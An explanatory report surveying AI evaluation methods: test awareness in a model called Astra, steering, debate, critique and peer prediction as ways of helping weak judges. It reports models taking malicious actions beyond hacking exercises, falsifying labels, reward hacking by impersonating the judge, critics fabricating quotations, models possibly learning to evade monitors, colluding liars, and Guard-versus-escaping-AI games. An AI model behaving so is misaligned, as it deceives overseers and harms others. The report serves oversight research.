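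Capable models can still find flaws in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In fact, other language models simulated everything outside the exercise. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra took malicious actions beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

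Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the 60 runs are weak evidence of how it would act on real systems. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that behaves worse in apparent simulations can do real harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. AISI has begun follow-up experiments to find out how much the suspicion influences Astra's actions.

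### Replaying real work

A developer can reuse real tasks instead of inventing realistic ones. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one, and used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

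To check whether the replays were realistic, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of original and replayed work and asked it to pick the original. It chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so the replays were evidently close to the originals. But GPT-5.6 Sol is the weaker model, so this comparison cannot show what Astra might notice. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives the last figure less weight because several models had done that work.

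The replays also cover only OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI cautions against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside users. Another problem is that the monitor flagged misbehaviour based on the model's written reasoning.

### Reading the reasoning

OpenAI uses a language model to search the tested model's reasoning for "metagaming" and "oversight gaming". Metagaming is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result should mean. OpenAI suggests treating an evaluation with metagaming much like one whose questions leaked into the training data. It also acknowledges that the monitor can only interpret the text and cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

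This check misses whatever the model does not write down. Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and more often omits the evidence that a monitor needs. Astra is also better at following instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. On medium-length reasoning, it followed them 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A small number of flags for Astra is therefore weaker evidence than the same number for GPT-5.6 Sol.

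METR had foreseen this problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra does show fewer faults. When OpenAI gave both models hacking problems that were mostly too hard for them, it planted an easier but unauthorised target that also held a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI believes better training explains the difference, and it may well be right, but this result alone cannot rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection.

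### Suppressing the signs of awareness

A developer can also use steering, which means changing the model's internal activations while it answers. The developer compares activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, finds the direction in which they differ, and pushes the activations away from the "test" side. If the model then behaves worse, its recognition of the test was probably improving its original score.

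*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a trial of this method on a model that researchers had trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only when tested. Steering the model towards ordinary use reduced the annotations, so the method can work.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, steering made the later Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

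Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open models or with the developer's help. The model may also still partly recognise the test after steering, or steering may disturb something unrelated to tests. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help show whether the behaviour changes because the model is less aware of being tested or because its activations were disturbed.

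### Does recognition change behaviour?

Sceptics accept that models recognise tests but doubt that this changes their behaviour much. Knecht and colleagues inserted sentences about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites this result and another by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. The difference exceeded one percentage point in only 5 of 25 models.

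Hobbhahn reports that removing test awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences appear absent, so recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

Averaging over several models may explain part of the disagreement, because opposite effects partly cancel. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a notice that safety researchers would review the answer made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the test in its reasoning. In the draft report behind that post, Jonnalagadda (2026) describes the analysis of behaviour across eight models as exploratory, so the individual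 figures need confirmation.

Deleting a sentence the model wrote about being tested does not remove whatever led the model to write it, so finding no change after such an edit does not show that recognising a test without saying so has no effect. The sceptics are right that a high rate of test awareness does not by itself invalidate a score, but models and behaviours differ too much for their results to justify assuming that the effect is zero for a new model.

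It is still unclear whether Astra acts differently when tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days. In OpenAI's replays, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test. However, this comparison does not account for cases where a model recognised a test without saying so.

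A steering experiment on Astra would give more direct evidence, and we could use its result directly in the formula for the gap. Suppose the model recognised tests 60 percentage points more often than it mistook real conversations for tests. If suppressing awareness lowered the share of safe answers by 5 points, the test would overstate safety by about 3 points. If it lowered the share by 30 points, the test would overstate safety by 18 points.

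## Helping a weak judge with stronger models

A weak judge may miss a model's mistakes even if the model behaves in a test exactly as it does in use. A tester can try to raise the judge's q by giving the judge help from models as able as the one being evaluated. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more able than their supervisors.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

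Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the judge has to say whether the program is correct. The program counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. This is wrong for years such as 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, a rule the judge has forgotten.

In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. A consultant arguing that the program is correct can truthfully say that it gives the right result for 2024, 2025 and 2028, and the judge will discover the error only by asking about a year like 2100. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

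In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers over a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. The model arguing for "incorrect" can point to the year 2100. Its opponent must then either deny the century rule for leap years, which the judge can look up, or change the subject.

In critique, a model looks for flaws in the answer and reports any it finds. Here the critique would be that the program fails for 2100, and the judge could run the program to check.

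### The argument for debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. The argument for it has four premises:

1. When an answer is wrong, a strong model can find the flaw.
2. A debater wins only if its opponent loses, so it gains by exposing the opponent's mistakes.
3. A lie is harder to defend than to refute.
4. The judge can tell a sound refutation from an unsound one.

If all four hold, the debater with the true answer has the advantage, and the judge chooses correctly more often than it would alone. The argument depends most on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also treats as the condition for debate to reward honesty. If lies were as easy to defend as to refute, competition would only give both debaters a reason to mislead the judge.

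The claim is plausible for the leap-year program, because a single year is enough to refute the lie. It is less plausible for a long research report, where a false conclusion can depend on a hundred small steps and the judge cannot tell which one is wrong. Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument that is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. They have designed more complicated forms of debate to reduce the problem, but so far the support for these designs is mostly mathematical.

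### Where debate beat the judge alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and an unaided judge on nine sets of 128 questions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

The judges were weaker in two ways. For three sets of questions, only the debaters and consultants could read an article containing the answer. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. For five other sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same text, so the judges were weaker only in ability. The ninth set combined text with images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

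Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50% when the consultant is wrong half the time. The table therefore compares debate with the unaided judge.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
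| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate therefore helped mainly when the judge lacked information, and helped little or not at all when the judge lacked only ability. When information was missing, every judge did better reading the article itself than relying on debate, so a tester who can give the judge the missing document should do that first.

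Accuracy can hide a benefit that matters in an evaluation. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, which raised q, and slightly more of the right ones, which lowered p.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. A judge with p = 0.98 and q = 0.10 would judge 89.2% of the model's answers correctly, while a judge with p = 0.90 and q = 0.60 would judge only 87.0% correctly. But the second judge would catch six times as many mistakes. Combined with the second judge's marks, 200 expert labels would be worth about 243 expert labels alone, compared with 204 when combined with the first judge's marks.

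### Is a lie harder to defend?

Some of the best evidence that debate can help a weaker judge comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by best-of-n sampling, keeping the arguments that a model without the story found most convincing. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall, so judges' accuracy rose. When the researchers did the same with consultants, who argue for an answer without an opponent, accuracy fell because consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one.

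Stories with verified quotations are a favourable setting for debate, though, because a liar cannot invent a quotation. Kenton and colleagues used a wider set of tasks and found that the right answer was still usually easier to argue for, but that this advantage did not grow as clearly with the debaters' strength. They also note that developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them unusually poor liars.

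*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that defending a false answer is lying only if the debater believes the answer is false. It found that models argued more persuasively for what they believed, although their arguments against their own beliefs did better in comparisons of quality, especially for clarity and relevance. This suggests that debate works better against lies than against honest mistakes. If two copies of a model share a false belief about a drug dose, the copy defending the true dose has to argue against its own belief and may be less persuasive.

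### When people are the judges

Khan and colleagues also recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test phase. With debate, these judges were nearly as accurate as people who could read the story.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Consultants did worse partly because they had no opponent who could bring up evidence they kept from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human consultants in which judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

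*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The judges were people with no expertise in the 10 scientific and technological topics, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

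The title is somewhat stronger than these figures justify. An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and the debate group began ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the final nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

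Model judges had less room to improve because they already did well alone. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discuss their verdicts after the debate. A judge alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could count against the idea that lies are harder to defend. However, they had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may simply have stuck to their instructions. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

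### Does the judge use the help?

Finding a flaw doesn't help if the judge ignores it or accepts invented flaws as readily as real ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model that saw the same problem judged whether the solution was correct.

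In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic improved the judge's marking. The share of wrong solutions that the judge passed fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with open consultancy, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. So q rose and p barely changed. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at marking solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions always occurred together, so we can't tell which matters more.

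Argument after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no benefit from three rounds instead of one. For marking a fixed set of answers, critique therefore seems to give most of the benefit of debate with less work. Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics also invent flaws.

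### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments asked models to argue without training them to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate about stories the judge could not read, and the judge's accuracy rose. A harder test is whether a critic can keep the judge from being misled while a developer trains a model to satisfy that judge.

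In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using only the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them before training was a third complete. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge's marking stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

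The rivalry produced criticism, as the argument for debate predicts, but much of it was poor. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply partly offset the damage. The researchers think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

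Using critics that were not trained with the model worked no better than using no critic. A tester's fixed critic may therefore stop helping once a developer trains against it. None of these experiments shows what would happen if two debaters cooperated to deceive the judge.

### From a capability gap to a probability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how often oversight will succeed at a given capability gap. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. From the results of many matches, they give each model a rating in each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's,

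probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini that is 200 points ahead leaves the Guard with 24%.

The researchers use Chatbot Arena scores to connect these ratings with general ability. They assume that a model below some level of ability cannot play the game, that above this level its rating rises in a straight line with ability, and that the rating stops rising once there is nothing left to learn. The slopes of the two lines show whether extra ability helps the Guard or the Houdini more.

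They applied this to four games. The table gives the estimated chance of success against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability. At that gap, the stronger model would win about 91% of votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
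| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, since a judge that tosses a coin wins half of all debates. Random players almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, more able judges did better in most of the debate tests, and more able debaters were no harder to judge.

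The estimates assume that the Guard can close a large gap in ability in steps, by supervising a slightly stronger model that then becomes the Guard for the next one. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points more able than the first Guard, each point of ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of equal ability.

| Steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
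|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier to get right, but there are more of them, so beyond some number of steps the chance of getting them all right falls again. Multiplying the chances for each step also assumes that failures are independent, but models that share blind spots may fail at the same steps.

A tester should not apply these percentages to a real evaluation. Arena scores partly measure what voters like, the researchers prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, and the planted sabotage was often obvious to people. The probability of winning a game is also neither p nor q. But a tester can use the same method, measuring p and q on the actual task with several judges of different ability to see how quickly both fall as the gap between judge and model widens.

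### Surer but no more accurate

In consultancy experiments where the model is wrong half of the time, people have reason to be suspicious. In practice, they usually know that the model is mostly right, so they are tempted to accept whatever it says. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check a model when they know it is mostly right.

In one experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

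GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list of suggestions were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many counted it as support for the answer when they found no evidence against it. The list may have been too poor to help. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

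A team can also beat both the person and the model without detecting any of the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70% on average. The model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to the others, the team scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, even though q is zero on the questions the person cannot answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that this strategy probably explains part of an influential earlier result in which people working with a model outperformed both. The strategy gives no protection when the questions become too hard for the person.

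Confidence can still help a tester choose which verdicts to trust, if the tester has first checked, on questions with known answers, that more confident verdicts are more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

### Deciding whether to add help

AI developers have studied these methods, but there is little sign that they rely on them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. Developers may use them without saying so, and whether they use them also depends on which practices count. For example, the same paper says that Anthropic's safeguards for AI-written code include automatic reviews,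 which resemble critique. In any case, a tester cannot point to an established record of success.

A critic is most likely to help when it can point to something the judge can check, such as an input year that makes a program fail. The tester can find out beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge by having each separately mark answers whose correct marks are known. If it is no better, there is little reason to add it.

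If the critic is better, the judge should mark the known answers with and without its help. A model judge can mark the same answers twice in separate runs, but a person remembers the first attempt, so different people should mark the two versions. The tester then compares p, q and confidence. In this invented result, the critic has mainly made the judge surer:

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
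|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (p) | 95% | 97% |
| Bad answers rejected (q) | 40% | 42% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 85% |

The known answers should include some that the critic gets wrong. Otherwise, a judge that accepts everything the critic says would look as good as one that checks the critic's claims.

Measuring how much a critic improves a judge can take more expert labels than the improvement saves. If a critic raises the invented judge's q from 0.40 to 0.50 without changing p, 200 expert labels become worth about 254 instead of 233. If the critic corrects the judge on 14% of bad answers and misleads it on 4%, the tester needs about 140 bad answers, each judged with and without the critic, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. When only one answer in ten is bad, finding them takes about 1,400 expert labels. The check is therefore worthwhile if the tester will use the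 same judge and critic many times, or can get known bad answers without paying experts. If nobody can say which answers are bad, the tester cannot measure q and needs a method that works without known answers, such as peer prediction.

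## Ranking models without ground truth by peer prediction

A tester can compare models even when nobody knows which answers are right, because answers to the same question carry information about each other. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a third party predict others' answers.

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people do best by being honest. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 for reports that nobody can verify, such as customers' ratings of a product. In 2024 Lu, Xu and colleagues extended it to written reports by having language models make the predictions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used it to evaluate and train language models.

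### Why predictions reveal knowledge

In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle from a 1982 American university entrance exam. The puzzle is to find how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although the obvious answer is 3 and the exam's answer key was wrong. The extra turn comes from travelling around the large circle.

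Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A listener who can't do the geometry could therefore ask two people for their answers and their predictions of each other's answers, and trust the one who predicted the other's answer correctly.

But this scheme is easy to cheat. A person could predict honestly but answer the puzzle at random, which would make their answer impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask each model only for an answer and leave the predicting to a third party.

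### How the score works

Each round has three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that predicts the target's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the other two. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where P is the expert's probability and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.20 before seeing the source's answer. If the probability rises to 0.50 afterwards, the source earns log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. If it falls to 0.15, the source loses 0.29.

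The answers in the experiments were mostly 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning, so the researchers did not have the expert guess a whole answer. They measured the probability it assigned to each word of the target's actual answer, given the words before it. The expert's prompt contained three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The researchers repeated the measurement without the source's answers and took the difference. Every model served as both source and target, and its final score was its average as a source.

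### Why honesty should pay

Suppose two models answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, honest answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert given these figures and the source's answer raises its probability that the target gives the same answer from 0.50 to 0.68. The source then scores 0.307 if the answers match and −0.446 if they don't. The table assumes that the target is honest.

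| What the source reports | Matches the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes | 68% | 0.066 |
| A random answer | 50% | −0.069 |
| The opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.205 |

The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues generalises this. It assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models and experts assign the same probability to each combination of answers. Under that assumption, no model can raise its expected score by answering dishonestly if all the others answer honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

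But if the target also reports the opposite of what it believes, the two models again match 68% of the time, and the lying source scores the same 0.066. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the 2005 method, where honesty is only one of many equilibria and uninformative answers can score at least as well.

"Honest" here means reporting what the model believes, so a sincere mistake counts as honest.

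The shared prior is a demanding assumption. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, call the original method's dependence on it a significant obstacle. The second theorem of Qiu and colleagues therefore lets the models disagree, as long as their priors come from the same population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then nearly optimal if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

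16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how much one model's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ. ε is the most a model can gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers.

If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, either factor can change a probability by at most 2.7 times. Four-option questions would then need about 1,470 participants and as many experts to hold the gain from lying under 0.1 with 95% probability. Free text of up to 1,000 characters would need more than a million of each. A version of the condition mentioned in the proof uses ε² and would require even more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer. However, the experiments used only a few models, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover their results.

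### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues combined several public test sets into 37,079 questions from 85 fields, and used the correct answers only to check the results.

They first tested whether training on peer-prediction scores could repair a model trained to deceive. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings did.

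The paper takes this as a sign that peer prediction withstands optimisation pressure, but the test was mild. The researchers scored the answers before training began, so the model could not search for answers that exploit the expert. In addition, three of the four participants were honest.

The next experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The participants in each test were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some copies were told to give false but extremely convincing answers, and a further step removed any admission that an answer was false. The experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same models also served as ordinary judges, rating each answer from 1 to 10.

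The researchers measured resistance to deception by how well the scores predicted which answers were honest. They used logistic regression to turn each score into a probability, then averaged −log(probability given to the correct label). Lower averages are better, and assigning 50% to every answer gives 0.69.

Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because they gave its false answers higher marks. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Adding participants made the scores more reliable, and combining several experts usually beat the best one alone.

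A model told to lie may not resemble one that has learned to mislead, so the researchers repeated the test with the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF. They found the same trend. They also tried participants from different companies, in case the expert was only detecting that honest copies of one model write alike.

### Is a weaker expert really better?

The paper claims that peer prediction resists deception better as the capability gap between the expert and the participants widens. It compares the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more harm than with a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone.

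Another possible reason is that a capable expert can recognize a lie. It has read three of the source's earlier answers, and if those were also false, it may learn to infer the truth from the source's lies. The lies would then help the expert predict the target, and the source would earn points for them.

The paper's detailed results only partly support the claim. The researchers ran an honest and a deceptive copy of each of six models, ranging from 0.36 billion to about 7 billion parameters, and counted how often the honest copy scored higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

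| Expert | Qwen 7B as participant | Qwen 1.5B as participant | Average over six participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 80% | 74% | 73% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 77% | 73% | 72% |
| Qwen 3B | 44% | 62% | 58% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 81% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 67% | 62% |

The largest Qwen expert had the best average, and it did particularly well with a much smaller participant. The 3B expert did worse than guessing on Qwen 7B. Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B are about the same size but performed differently, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to choosing an expert, as it is to choosing a judge.

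A separate comparison tested whether the scores tracked correct answers instead of honesty. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

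For this task, a tester with only a very small model should prefer peer prediction. A tester with a 7B model should use that model as an ordinary judge, because higher peer-prediction scores went with wrong answers when the 7B model was the expert in this comparison. Qwen 7B may still be a good expert for detecting deception, which is a different task.

Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong mark are always low. This explains why the figures are small, but not why some are negative. When they averaged the results by field, the correlation rose to 0.50, but it varied widely between fields, from 0.82 for biology and 0.80 for mathematics to 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

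### Collusion and shared misconceptions

The yes/no example suggests that peer prediction could fail when most participants lie, and in one experiment it did. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the expert was Mistral 7B. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher.

SmolLM-360M did better as the expert. It favoured the honest copies when half the participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three out of four were. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception on its own generally lowered its score. The copies didn't coordinate their lies, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did.

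Participants can also agree on a falsehood without lying. Suppose most models have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, and the expert gives that dose a probability of 0.40. A source that repeats it might raise the probability to 0.80 and score 0.69, while a source that gives the right dose might lower it to 0.30 and score −0.29. Shared errors, which *Great Models Think Alike* measured and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines in panels of judges, are therefore a problem for peer prediction too.

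In theory, a better-informed source can avoid this loss, because its answer lets the expert work out how less informed models will answer. In the circle puzzle, an explanation of the extra turn might also include the reason people forget it. But the expert has to draw the right inference, and a very weak model may not.

Peer prediction also gives a model no incentive to reveal information that no other model has, because revealing it doesn't help anyone predict the others' answers. This problem affects the new models that people most want to evaluate. To address both this and collusion, Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group, in which no model can be sure that it alone has a piece of information. The talk's speaker was not satisfied with this remedy, calling it more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

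### When the expert's probabilities are wrong

The argument for honesty depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting an answer without adding information cannot increase its mutual information with another answer. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average peer-prediction score equals the mutual information, so padding or flattery cannot raise the average score.

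But the expert only estimates these probabilities. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how estimation errors weaken the guarantee for a family of measures that includes the same log ratio. If the estimated score is off by at most ε on average, a manipulation can raise it by at most 2ε. The error must stay within ε for manipulated answers as well as ordinary ones, and a model's estimates are likely to be worst on strange answers. In the yes/no example, an error of 0.07 would be enough to cancel the difference between honest and random answers.

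Writing style is one cause of error, because a source that writes like the target can make the target's words easier to predict without providing any useful information. Xu and colleagues report that earlier researchers found it important to rewrite answers in a uniform style before scoring them word by word.

They also tested such measures on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Model judges agreed best with human ratings but were open to manipulation, while the measures based on mutual information were much harder to manipulate. The most robust measure was a new one that splits a reference text into separate claims. It rewards an answer for supporting those claims and penalises it for supporting claims from an unrelated task, which discourages statements vague enough to fit anything.

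### What a tester can do with the scores

Peer prediction ranks models but doesn't measure how often each one is truthful. Two models that are truthful 60% and 50% of the time could get the same ranking as two that are truthful 99% and 98% of the time. The scores also depend on which other models take part.

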